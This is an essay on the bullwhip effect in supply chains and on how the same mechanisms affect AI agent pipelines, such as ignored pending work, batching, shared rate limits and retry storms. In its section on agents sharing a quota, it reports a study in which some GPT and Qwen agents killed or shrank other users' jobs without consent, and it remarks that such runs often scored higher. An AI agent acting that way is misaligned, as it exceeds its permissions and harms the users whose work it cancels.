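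One of Sterman's players, who ran the factory in the team called Grizzly, behaved much like this, with a = 0.65 and b = 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory player amplified the swing, raising orders from 4 to 50, a gain of about 2.9. The factory player in another team, Suds, had a = 0.35 and counted everything in transit. The distributor in Suds was more erratic and at one point ordered 50 cases, but the factory player damped the swings, with a gain of 0.85.

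Team costs averaged $2,028, compared with $204 under the best settings, and little of the excess came from random variation in the players' decisions. When Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their behaviour, which kept the systematic part of their decisions and removed the erratic part, costs fell by only about 5%.

After the beer game, the players blamed their customers. When asked to draw customer demand, most drew a wave with peaks between 12 and 40 cases. Demand had actually risen once and then stayed flat, which some players refused to believe. Anyone who blames demand will look for a better forecast, but Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores the beer in transit from ordering too much.

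Sterman thought it likely that individual managers in real firms keep track of their own orders but that nobody knows the total supply on its way to a market. When office space is scarce, for example, developers who each keep track of their own projects may together build too much because they don't know one another's plans.

### Amplification when everyone knows the demand

Sterman's players didn't know what customers would buy, so they had some reason to take every large order as a sign that demand had changed. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed that reason by telling everyone that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and leaving this written on a board throughout the game. The beer game already excludes the other classic causes, since it has no discounts for large orders, no price changes and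 no customers competing for scarce beer. In theory, each player should have set a fixed target and passed on every order unchanged.

The players were 44 business students in 11 teams. Order variance rose in 27 of the 33 steps (82%) from one stage to the next. Between retailer and factory it grew about 5.4 times, almost exactly as much as in Sterman's game, so knowing the pattern of demand had apparently not helped.

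Croson and Donohue also found that, on average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case in transit reduced it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave less weight to beer in transit than to beer in stock. In a less formal session with 20 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, variance rose in 75% of the steps. With so few teams, that result was of borderline statistical significance.

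Demand still varied from week to week in this study, and only the retailer saw customers' purchases. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues removed that uncertainty by having customers buy 4 cases every week. They announced this in advance, tested whether players had understood it, and displayed the number on every screen. Each stage began with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases at every step of the delivery. If everyone had ordered 4 cases every week, players would have incurred no costs.

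Variance rose in 79% of the steps between stages. On average, a team's largest weekly factory order was 215 cases. These figures exclude two of the ten teams as outliers, one of which had a wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. The median player took only 8% of orders in transit into account.

Because demand was constant, the disturbance had to come from the players. Before anything unusual had happened to them, 72% had ordered something other than 4 cases, usually more and usually in the first week. Several explained afterwards that they wanted extra stock in case their teammates behaved erratically. But a player who starts without stock can build it up only by ordering more, which puts the supplier into backlog. The supplier then orders more as well, which is the erratic behavior the player feared. Croson and colleagues use the term coordination risk for the risk that comes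 from not knowing how one's partners will decide.

They tried three ways of reducing the damage. When they explained the best ordering rule to everyone, the median standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4. When they gave each person three computer-run teammates that followed the rule, it fell to 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the original game, who also faced steady incoming orders. Neither change taught people to count the beer in transit, although the explanation had told players outright to do so. The median share they counted rose only from 8% to 10% and 14% respectively, differences that could easily be chance.

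The third remedy was to start every stage with 12 cases of stock. This reduced the median standard deviation to 3.8 and the median team cost from $9,151 to $1,890. The saving was large even though holding those 48 cases to the end of the game would alone have cost $1,152. The result depends on a backlog costing twice as much as stock. For fresh food or made-to-order machinery, the extra stock might cost more than the swings it prevents.

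Extra stock didn't correct the underlying error either. Players still took only about a quarter of orders in transit into account, and variance still rose in 62% of the steps, though that was only weak evidence of amplification. Croson and colleagues suggest that players with a cushion corrected shortfalls less aggressively. The median share of a shortfall that players corrected each week was 26%, compared with 47% without the extra stock, but the difference was only borderline significant. In a simulation with the typical player's settings, lowering that share from 47% to 28% cut the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10.

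### Agents that act before the results are in

If an AI agent that orders goods sets its target from a moving average, the formula applies to it just as it does to a firm. If the agent doesn't count its orders in transit, it will order too much. The formula doesn't predict how well language models manage their orders in the beer game.

The mechanism may also appear where no goods are involved. Suppose an agent manages a website and adds servers when pages load slowly. A new server takes ten minutes to start, but the agent checks the site every two minutes and requests five more servers each time the pages are slow. By the time the first five are running, it has requested 25. Once the pages load quickly, the agent finds that it has far too many servers and may shut them down just as fast. In supply chain terms, the running servers are its stock, the ten minutes are its lead time, and the 20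 servers still starting are its orders in transit.

An agent that ignores time can make three errors. It can act on stale state, which is information that has become false since the agent read it. It can also request work that is already under way, or judge a correction before the correction has had time to work. Language models have trouble with time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which an agent had to decide whether to use a tool, given how much time had passed since earlier messages. The models often relied too much or too little on old results. *ChronoState* (2026) describes the same two failures as overusing stale context and repeating tool calls unnecessarily.

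Agents that control physical equipment have a similar difficulty. *Words to World* (2026) included tests in which agents had to bring a device or a room into a required state by a deadline. Agents built on Codex and Claude Code, two widely used coding systems, frequently scheduled the right kind of action but still missed the required state. They needed to keep track of pending actions and check whether those actions had worked, which is very close to what Sterman's players failed to do. But a missed deadline doesn't show that the agents overcorrected, since they might equally have done too little.

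Delay is harmful even when an agent keeps perfect records, because the world changes while it thinks. *Retriever* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, states formally that a decision cannot depend on anything observed while it is being computed. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) measured the effect of delay in simulated emergencies that continued while the agent was deciding. Delay had little effect on simple rule-based agents, which decide almost instantly. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 lost 0.12 on the main performance score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.41. Both models are now old, but the larger loss for the newer one suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily cope better with delay, particularly if it takes longer to answer.

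Training can help agents handle delays. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), agents learned when to check on unfinished tasks by combining general knowledge of how long such tasks take with their own record of earlier waits. They made fewer unnecessary checks, though results varied by model and the delays were simulated. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) found that robots handled delayed information well only if their training had included it. The success rate also rose from 31.9% to 37.5% when the software choosing a robot's next movements accounted for movements it had already committed to, much as a supply chain manager counts orders in transit.

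Delays also affect the training of AI models, where many computers often work in parallel and some send corrections based on an outdated version of the model. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) summarises earlier mathematical work showing that such training still settles down if the size of each correction shrinks as the longest delay grows. Players who ignore orders in transit can likewise limit the damage by correcting less of a shortfall each week. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting more outdated data slows the early part of training. These findings concern how models learn, and a pipeline of finished models may behave differently.

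These experiments show that agents make the kind of mistake that causes amplification in the beer game, but none of them passes a distortion through a chain of agents and measures its size at each stage. They don't test whether the mistake grows from stage to stage outside a simulated supply chain, which probably depends on whether the agents control something like stock.

Croson and colleagues could not get people to count orders in transit by telling them to. Software developers have an advantage over the managers of a beer factory here, because a program can keep a list of pending requests and subtract them before the agent decides how much more to request. In the website example, the list would show the agent that five servers were already starting and that it needed no more. If several agents look after the same website, they need a shared list. Otherwise, each may request servers for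 the same slow pages, like property developers who all build offices in response to the same shortage.

A program can also keep agents from reacting twice to the same observation. *ROAR* (2026), a test of agents in fast multiplayer games, gives every observation a version number, and each agent records the latest one it has used. If an agent has no action ready, the game carries out a default one instead of waiting.

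### Text pipelines that run once

The bus pipeline runs once, with no stock to refill or orders to repeat, so L and p have no counterpart in it. The same is true of many other text pipelines, such as one that translates a document, edits the translation and then summarises it, or one that extracts figures from invoices and enters them in a table. Errors can pass through these pipelines, and an agent may make them worse, but not for the reason that a shop orders 27 cases after selling 25. Information may also become outdated. If the price of buses changes while the analyst is working, for instance, the report will be wrong by the size of the change, but this doesn't set off an oscillation.

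Delay matters again when agents in a text pipeline act repeatedly on the same material. Suppose the reviewer agent tells the writer agent that a 12-page report is 4 pages too long, and the writer starts cutting. Before the new draft is ready, the reviewer rereads the old one and sends the same comment. If the writer applies both comments, the report shrinks to 4 pages instead of 8, and the reviewer asks for more text. Labelling each comment with the draft it refers to would prevent this, as would making the reviewer wait for the new draft.

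Repeated work is often less harmful in text than in a warehouse. If an agent asks twice for the price of a charging station, it gets the same answer and wastes some computing time. If it orders 40 buses twice, it could buy 40 too many. The risk therefore depends more on whether a repeated request has a further effect on the world than on whether the handoffs are in words.

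## Batching and buying ahead

A firm's orders can swing simply because it orders less often than it sells, even if nobody forecasts anything or loses track of what is on the way. If a shop sells exactly 4 cases of beer a day and orders only what it has sold, but does so every fifth day, its wholesaler receives an order for 20 cases and then no orders for four days.

### Why firms order in lots

Some of the cost of an order is the same for 4 cases as for 400. In the 1990s, Procter & Gamble estimated that it spent between $35 and $75 processing each customer invoice, because employees had to step in at many points. A full truck is also much cheaper per case than a half-empty one, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review, a truckload of most products lasts a month or more.

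Schedules can also cause batching. Many manufacturers run their planning software once a month and send their purchase orders right afterwards. Salespeople with quarterly targets rush to close deals before the quarter ends. The US Navy found that its recruiters signed up more people just before their own evaluations.

### Ten buyers and one supplier

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang calculate the orders a supplier receives when many buyers batch their orders. Every R days, each of N buyers orders the amount it has sold since its last order. Each buyer's daily sales have mean m and variance σ², and sales are independent across days and buyers.

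Suppose 10 buyers each order every 5 days and sell an average of 4 cases a day, with a variance of 4. Together they sell an average of 40 cases a day, with a variance of 10 × 4 = 40. If they all ordered daily, the orders the supplier receives each day would also have a variance of 40.

With batching, one order covers five days, so it averages 20 cases and has a variance of 5 × 4 = 20. On an average day, two buyers order. The supplier's daily total varies because orders differ in size and because the number of buyers ordering changes from day to day:

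variance of orders = (average number ordering × variance of one order) + (average order² × variance of the number ordering)

The first part is 2 × 20 = 40, the same as the variance of demand. The second part is the variance that batching adds, and it depends on timing.

If the buyers' ordering days are random, each buyer has a one in five chance of ordering on any given day. The variance of the number ordering is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the second part is 20² × 1.6 = 640. If all ten order on the same day, the number ordering is 10 on one day and 0 on the next four, which has a variance of 16, and the second part is 6,400. If the buyers take turns, two a day, the number ordering never changes and the second part is zero.

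| Timing | Variance of orders | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly staggered | Nσ² | 40 |
| Random | Nσ² + m²N(R − 1) | 680 |
| Synchronized | Nσ² + m²N²(R − 1) | 6,440 |

The staggered result is exact only when the buyers divide evenly among the days. With 12 buyers and five days, two days have three orders each and the other three have two each. The variance of orders is then 144, compared with 48 for demand, but this is still far below the 816 that random timing would produce.

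More buyers make daily orders steadier only if they order at random times. With 10 such buyers, the standard deviation of daily orders is about 65% of the average, and with 100 it is about 21%. If the buyers are synchronized, it stays at about 200% regardless of their number. Synchronized ordering is common because many firms plan by the month. Lee and colleagues report that some manufacturers receive more than 70% of their monthly orders in the last week.

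The variance ratio in the synchronized case is 161, but the gain is only 1, because each extra case a customer buys adds one case to the shop's next order. The rest of the variance comes from the schedule and would remain even if sales never changed.

Ordering by the full truckload can amplify a small change in sales. Suppose a shop sells 20 cases a day and orders a truckload of 100 whenever it has sold 100. If customers buy one case fewer than usual, the shop has sold only 99 by the fifth day and waits until the sixth to order. A drop of 1 case in sales has reduced the fifth day's order by 100 cases, although the next day's order makes up the difference.

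Batching on a fixed schedule doesn't multiply variance at each step of a chain, as forecast updating does. If the supplier in the example orders every five days, the variance of its orders is 6,440, whether its own buyers are synchronized or staggered. Another firm with the same five-day cycle adds no variance. If that firm orders every ten days instead, the variance rises to 14,440. Staggering the shops' orders therefore does little for a brewery if the wholesaler then combines them into one.

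### Buying ahead of price changes

When a manufacturer offers a temporary discount, buyers stock up and then stop ordering until they have used up the extra. Lee and colleagues model a retailer whose supplier switches unpredictably between a high and a low price. The cheapest policy is to order up to a higher stock level when the price is low and a lower one when it is high.

Suppose the retailer's target is 100 cases during a discount and 30 otherwise, and it sells 20 cases a week. It fills up to 100 during a discount, and then the price rises. For three weeks it orders nothing. In the fourth week it has 20 cases left and orders 10, and for the next four weeks it orders 20 a week. Then the discount returns and it orders 90. Over the nine weeks it orders the same 180 cases it sells, but the variance of its weekly orders is about 689, while the variance of its weekly sales is zero.

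Buying ahead is a form of batching in which the supplier's prices determine when customers order. It is especially harmful because a discount usually reaches many customers at once, so they order at the same time.

MIT Sloan Management Review cites estimates from the 1990s that buying ahead accounted for 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors, and for $75 billion to $100 billion of inventory. It also describes how the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb filled its distributors' warehouses through special deals in one quarter and then reported sales growth of 5% instead of the expected 13%. Its share price fell from $74 to $67, and a group of shareholders sued.

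### Cheaper orders, staggered deliveries and steady prices

The simplest remedy for batching is to make small orders cheaper to place. General Electric cut the cost of processing a purchase order from $50 to $5 by doing it electronically. In the textbook formula for the cheapest lot size, the lot size is proportional to the square root of the cost of placing an order, so cutting that cost tenfold would shrink the lot by about two-thirds.

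That helps little if the firm still waits for a full truck. Procter & Gamble therefore gave discounts to distributors who filled a truck with several products. If a distributor sells 4 cases a day of each of five products and a truck holds 100 cases, a truckload of one product lasts 25 days. A mixed truck brings 20 cases of each every five days, and the number of trucks stays the same. Logistics companies can also combine the loads of neighbouring shops, even competitors.

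Staggering changes the timing of each lot but not its size. Procter & Gamble gave its customers regular delivery appointments, which spread deliveries over the week.

Steady prices remove the reason to buy ahead. Over three years, Procter & Gamble cut its list prices by 12% to 24% and sharply reduced its promotions. In 1994 it reported its highest profit margins in 21 years and a larger market share, though the company was changing other things at the same time. Several grocery chains resisted the policy. A manufacturer that wants to keep its discounts can instead sell customers a large quantity at the low price and deliver it in equal instalments.

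### Bursts of agent work

Agent pipelines have two counterparts to a batch. A burst is many requests reaching a stage at once, which affects the load on that stage. A large handoff is the output of a long stretch of work that an agent passes on all at once, which affects how long an error goes unnoticed.

An agent that orders real goods once a week creates the same spikes as a manager who does so. It could order every day at almost no clerical cost, but each truck would cost as much as before.

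Suppose ten agents each write an average of 4 documents a day for one reviewer agent and submit them every fifth day. If their developers schedule all the submissions for Friday, the reviewer receives about 200 documents that day and none on the other four. Developers often break up such bursts by adding a random delay to each job. In the supply chain example, the equivalent change cuts the variance from 6,440 to 680. Spreading the agents evenly across the five days would cut it to 40. Prices could also synchronize the agents, since cheaper computing at night would give everyone a reason to run them then.

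The case for staggering agents is based on this arithmetic and the analogy with supply chains, not on measurements from real pipelines. A burst would add errors only indirectly, for instance if a human reviewer rushed through the pile or if agents repeated their requests while waiting.

Recent figures from software companies measure the volume of work rather than bursts. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify adapted its testing and its ability to undo changes to the higher volume. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated workflows recorded in August 2026 by CircleCI, which sells software testing services. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on separate copies of the code, where developers prepare changes, but by only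 17% on the main version, which suggests that developers were starting more work than they finished.

Confident Commit explains the consequence with Little's law, which says that in a stable system

average time to finish = average work in progress ÷ average work finished per week

A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes two weeks to finish each one. If AI agents let it work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. Staggering the work wouldn't help this team, because its problem is the average load.

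### Large handoffs

Suppose a coding agent writes a program in ten parts, each building on the one before, and makes a mistake in the first. If it submits each part for review before starting the next, a reviewer can catch the mistake before the agent builds on it, but if it submits all ten together, the other nine may already depend on the mistake. The same could happen in the bus pipeline if the researcher agent based a day's work on an invented price before passing on its findings.

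The broadest evidence on batch size comes from DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey by a Google research programme. It defined small-batch teams as those that changed few lines of code at a time, combined few changes in a release and assigned short tasks. In these teams, greater AI use was associated with a larger improvement in product quality and with less friction in people's work. In large-batch teams, AI use did not reduce friction. People's sense of their own effectiveness rose slightly less in small-batch teams, perhaps because producing a lot of code quickly feels productive.

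These comparisons are between survey respondents, so they don't show that small batches caused the difference. DORA also found that AI use was associated with less stable software, and suggested that large batches are partly to blame because they are harder to review. Google Cloud gives the same reason for keeping batches small. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

Coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that others can review before merging, provide more direct evidence. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 unmerged pull requests by five coding agents. About 28% conflicted with other changes to the same lines. The conflict rate rose with size, from 9.9% for requests that changed about 2 lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for the largest requests.

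Splitting a change would not necessarily reduce conflicts. If someone cut a 25-line change into twelve 2-line changes and each had an independent 9.9% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 71%. The version control software reports such conflicts immediately, so they are a poor measure of hidden errors.

Larger changes also seem to fare worse in review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests tended to be somewhat larger than merged ones, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues that found the same tendency for every agent. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the number of comments and reviews rose with size more clearly than time to merge had in earlier work. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies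 of the same collection of pull requests disagree even on the direction of size's effect, depending on which agents and projects they include.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the closest evidence on errors that reviewers miss. It examines later repairs to code that teams had already merged. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. Half of the repairs came in the first week. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, because earlier research found that agents' changes are smaller than people's.

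Agents' changes with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds of a repair. This fits the idea that larger handoffs hide more errors, but an agent may equally have made many commits because it was struggling. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also didn't report whether errors in larger changes took longer to find, so the claim that large handoffs keep errors hidden for longer still rests mainly on reasoning like that in the ten-part example.

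The problem may be easing in software. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reported early in the year that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix. By October, according to Confident Commit, oversized changes and broken builds were less of a problem, and the success rate on the main version had recovered from a five-year low.

Every handoff, however small, takes some fixed effort, just as every order has a fixed cost. A reviewer has to understand the surrounding work each time, and may miss a contradiction between two parts that arrive a day apart. If an agent summarises its work at every handoff, each summary may lose information. The best handoff size therefore depends on how long a check takes. If an automated test runs in seconds, it makes sense to hand over every part as soon as it is ready, but a human expert who needs an hour to get into the subject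 should probably receive several parts together.

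## Shortage gaming and repeated requests

When a product runs short, suppliers often divide their stock in proportion to what each customer ordered. A customer who needs 80 cases then has a reason to order more. This over-ordering is called shortage gaming, and it leaves the supplier unable to tell from the orders how much anyone wants. Shortage gaming takes some calculation about what other customers will do. Software can produce a similar excess of requests without any calculation, because many programs automatically repeat a request that fails.

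### Two wholesalers and 100 cases

Suppose a brewery can supply 100 cases a week and two wholesalers each need 80. The brewery divides the beer by orders:

share = supply × own order ÷ total orders

If both wholesalers order 80 cases, each receives 50. If one orders 320 while the other still orders 80, the first gets 100 × 320 ÷ 400 = 80 cases, everything it needs, and the second gets 20. But the second can get its full 80 cases by ordering 1,280, and the first's best reply to that is 5,120. If they both stop at 320, each receives 50, the same as if both had ordered only what they needed, but the brewery receives orders for 640 cases from customers who need 160.

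Suppose the brewery believes these orders and expands until it can fill them. Each wholesaler receives 320 cases, sells 80 that week and has enough left for three more weeks. Orders drop from 640 cases to zero, although demand never changed. If the wholesalers can cancel for free, orders may fall sharply even before the new beer is ready. In *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate To Great Bubbles?* (Gonçalves, 2002), retailers hedge by placing duplicate orders with several suppliers, which can leave the suppliers with idle capacity and unsold stock.

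Nothing in this example stops the escalation. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that proportional sharing may have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of orders that no buyer would want to change given what the others order. In that case, a buyer can justify an order of any size above its real need.

### The rationing game

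Real buyers usually limit how much they inflate their orders, because the shortage may end and leave them with everything they ordered. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang include this risk in a model they call the rationing game. Identical retailers place their orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If production covers all the orders, every retailer gets its full order; otherwise, the manufacturer divides the goods in proportion to orders.

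If supply were certain, a retailer would place the order that balances the expected cost of having one unit too many against the expected cost of having one too few. Ordering slightly more than that costs almost nothing when goods are plentiful, and in a shortage it gets the retailer a larger share of the goods it wants. Each retailer therefore orders more than it would with certain supply.

Suppose a missing case costs a wholesaler $4 and a surplus case $1, and there is a 50% chance that the brewery has only 100 cases and a 50% chance that it can fill any order. Each wholesaler will order 100 cases, because at that point ordering one more would raise its share in a shortage by a quarter of a case, worth $1, but leave it with one more surplus case, costing $1, if beer is plentiful. If the chance of a shortage rises to 80%, the same calculation gives 400 cases each. Customers still want 80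 cases from each wholesaler, so the increase comes entirely from the wholesalers' expectations.

The rationing game produces a bullwhip effect when demand varies, because retailers order roughly what they need in quiet periods and inflate their orders in busy ones. It can also spread along a chain when wholesalers inflate their orders to the manufacturer and retailers, expecting the wholesalers to run short, inflate their orders too. Forecast updating makes this worse, since a retailer that sees a jump in sales may raise its forecast and also assume that other retailers have seen the same jump.

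### Rules that invite inflated orders

*Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition* (Liu, 2012) describes two alternatives to proportional sharing for dividing scarce goods between two buyers. The linear rule subtracts the same number of cases from each order until the total fits the supply. The uniform rule fills the smaller order, up to half the supply, and gives the rest to the other buyer. The table shows how 100 cases are divided when one buyer needs 80 and the other needs 30, first with honest orders and then with the larger order inflated to 120.

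| Rule | Orders of 80 and 30 | Orders of 120 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 73 and 27 | 80 and 20 |
| Linear | 75 and 25 | 95 and 5 |
| Uniform | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |

Under the uniform rule, the larger buyer gains nothing by inflating its order, and the smaller buyer already has all it needs. Lariviere and Cachon prove that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which buyers order what they want.

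However, no allocation rule that makes buyers order honestly also maximises their total profit, as Cachon and Lariviere (1999) prove in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*. If both wholesalers need 80 cases, the uniform rule gives each of them 50 even if one could earn twice as much per case. Switching to an honest rule can even lower the profits of both the supplier and the buyers. Part of the reason may be that a supplier sometimes builds more capacity when its customers inflate their orders.

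The uniform rule may also stop working when the buyers compete for the same customers. Take two car dealers, and suppose that one can charge $100 minus the total number of cars the two of them sell, and the other $80 minus that total. (The prices are unrealistic, and I leave out what the dealers pay for the cars, but this keeps the arithmetic short.)

With unlimited supply, the two dealers would sell 40 and 20 cars. Suppose the manufacturer has 65, so there is initially no shortage. The weaker dealer can claim half of them, 32.5 on average, leaving its rival with the same number instead of 40. This raises the weaker dealer's profit from $400 to about $488, so it orders more than it would with unlimited supply.

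### Runs on a warehouse

For two decades, little field evidence supported the rationing game. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier reports of gaming at companies such as Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Cisco and found no proof in any of them. Hewlett-Packard's managers, for example, could not tell real orders from phantom ones.

Bray and colleagues studied a Chinese supermarket chain in which one warehouse supplies 73 large stores. Their data cover 1,370 days and 3,251 combinations of store and product. Store employees order from a spreadsheet that also shows the warehouse's stock. When that stock was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times, and the daily chance of an order from a store rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with the most data, and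 it was stronger for products that the warehouse rationed more often. Two store managers confirmed it in interviews and thought it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock.

The stores ordered extra goods to hoard them, not as a bluff. The warehouse took orders in sequence and filled nearly all of them completely or not at all, so a store that ordered double would receive double. Bray and colleagues compare the hoarding to a bank run. In their simplified model, each store normally keeps one unit of a product but wants more once a shortage looms. If each of 73 stores wants three units, they all order two more as soon as the warehouse is down to 146, which empties it at once. A rule that makes stores order only what they want doesn't prevent this, because they want the extra goods.

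To measure gaming's effect on the bullwhip, Bray and colleagues simulated stores that could not see the warehouse's stock. Gaming raised the ratio of the standard deviation of orders to that of demand, or of shipments to that of sales, by 6% to 19%, depending on the measure. Batching had a much larger effect. The estimate depends on their model of how the stores would otherwise have behaved, and it comes from everyday groceries that normally arrive within a day. Buyers of a scarce product that takes months to arrive may have much stronger reasons to hoard.

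### Remedies and their flaws

Lee and colleagues recommend dividing scarce goods by past sales, as General Motors did with its cars, so that a dealer gains nothing by ordering more today. But Cachon and Lariviere (1999) show in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* that dealers then compete earlier, through their sales. In their model, the dealer who sells more in a slack period has the difference reserved for it in the next shortage, and the dealers split the remaining cars equally. If one sells 40 and the other 30, and the manufacturer later has 100 cars, the first gets 10 + 45 = 55 and the second gets 45. Both therefore push sales in slack periods beyond the most profitable level, and neither gains an advantage over the other. The manufacturer benefits because its factory is busier. The supply chain as a whole can benefit when capacity is slightly tight, but it loses when capacity is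 very tight. New dealers may also do badly because they have little sales history.

Binding orders make it more expensive for buyers to exaggerate their needs. By contrast, in the example with a 50% chance of shortage, a generous return policy that cut the cost of a surplus case from $1 to 10 cents would raise each wholesaler's order from 100 cases to 1,000. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% after another four weeks, and must then buy the final amount. This shifts more risk to the buyer, which must take at least 59.5 units after a forecast of 100 even if its customers disappear. The buyer can still inflate its initial forecast.

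Suppliers can also share information about their capacity. According to Lee and colleagues, this can prevent hoarding against an imaginary shortage but won't resolve the competition for supply in a real one. Bray and colleagues found that sharing can do harm, because stores used the warehouse's stock level to decide when to hoard. Bray and colleagues therefore recommend hiding it. If a supplier published its stock only when it had plenty, customers would soon learn that an unpublished level means low stock. Rong, Snyder and Shen (2017), in *Bullwhip and reverse bullwhip effects under the rationing game*, combine information sharing with a way to reserve capacity, and show that the rationing game then always has an equilibrium.

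### Agents that share a quota

AI agents also face shortages. Language model providers usually cap the number of requests or tokens per minute, and several users' agents may share one limit. These rate limits affect agents that pass text as well as agents that order goods. The researcher agent can pass on its findings without using them up, but its computing time is limited.

If a scheduler divides computing time in proportion to the number of jobs, an agent can increase its share by splitting its work into more jobs. The uniform rule would remove that incentive. But an agent may be able to start copies of itself, which a wholesaler can't easily do, so the equal shares should go to users instead of agents.

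*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when users have separate agents that share a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to manage a queue of overnight jobs. For example, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically, and an agent can assign up to 100 workers to each. When the jobs together exceed the rate limit, the scheduler divides capacity in proportion to demand, so all the conditions for shortage gaming are present.

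In the other settings, agents share testing machines before a software release, appointments at a full clinic, or a group order or booking. The table compares a single agent that served everyone with teams whose members could message each other. The scores for computing and software are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic's score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

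| Setting | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Opus 5, single agent | Claude Sonnet 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

With the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

The main problem with the computing budget was inaction, not greed. In teams of 4, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once during the night. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Jobs started automatically, so an idle agent left its user's full demand in place, and the team used tokens on jobs that never finished. The GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored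 higher, perhaps because cutting almost any job was better than letting them all compete.

Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead helped teams of 4 and 8 beat the single agent. The comparison slightly favours the lead, since the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority. The group orders needed a different fix, because agents often checked out before a message about the special request had reached them. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the runs were just repeated.

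Paliskara and colleagues did not measure whether agents inflated their requests. A direct test would have two agents that each need 80 units draw on a shared supply of 100, and compare their requests under the proportional and uniform rules.

Agents can also overload a resource without asking for more than they need. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which it accepted, and the rejected agents had to try again. When agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten rejected agents then all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened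 in all 12 groups. Without the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. As in the Chinese supermarkets, a shared signal made everyone react at once.

In another test, nine agents learned that server A had just recovered from a failure. The servers could together have completed eight of the nine jobs. With four of the five models, the agents sent almost every request to A, so only about six jobs were completed. This was not shortage gaming, because it didn't serve the agents' own interests. When all the others chose A, an agent had a two in three chance of success there but would have been certain of a place at B. Telling agents how many others were waiting did not solve the problem.

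Giving each agent a different random number, without instructions for using it, raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It made little or no difference for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When all nine Sol agents received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. The numbers helped only by making the agents differ from one another, much as a supplier benefits when customers order on different days.

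### How one request becomes 64

Automatic retries need no strategy. Suppose the researcher agent in the bus pipeline asks a search tool for a price, the tool calls a search service, and the service queries a database. The agent, the tool and the service each make up to four attempts. If the database is down, the service tries it four times before reporting a failure. The tool calls the service four times, which makes 16 database requests, and the agent calls the tool four times, which makes 64:

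largest number of requests = attempts per layer ^ number of layers

Requests multiply most when the database is least able to handle them. If each database request has an independent 50% chance of failing, one question from the agent causes about 2 requests on average. At 90% it causes about 10, and at 100% it causes all 64. Each layer can amplify the load on the database with a gain of up to 4. Repeated attempts don't make the price in the findings less accurate, though an agent that never gets an answer might invent one.

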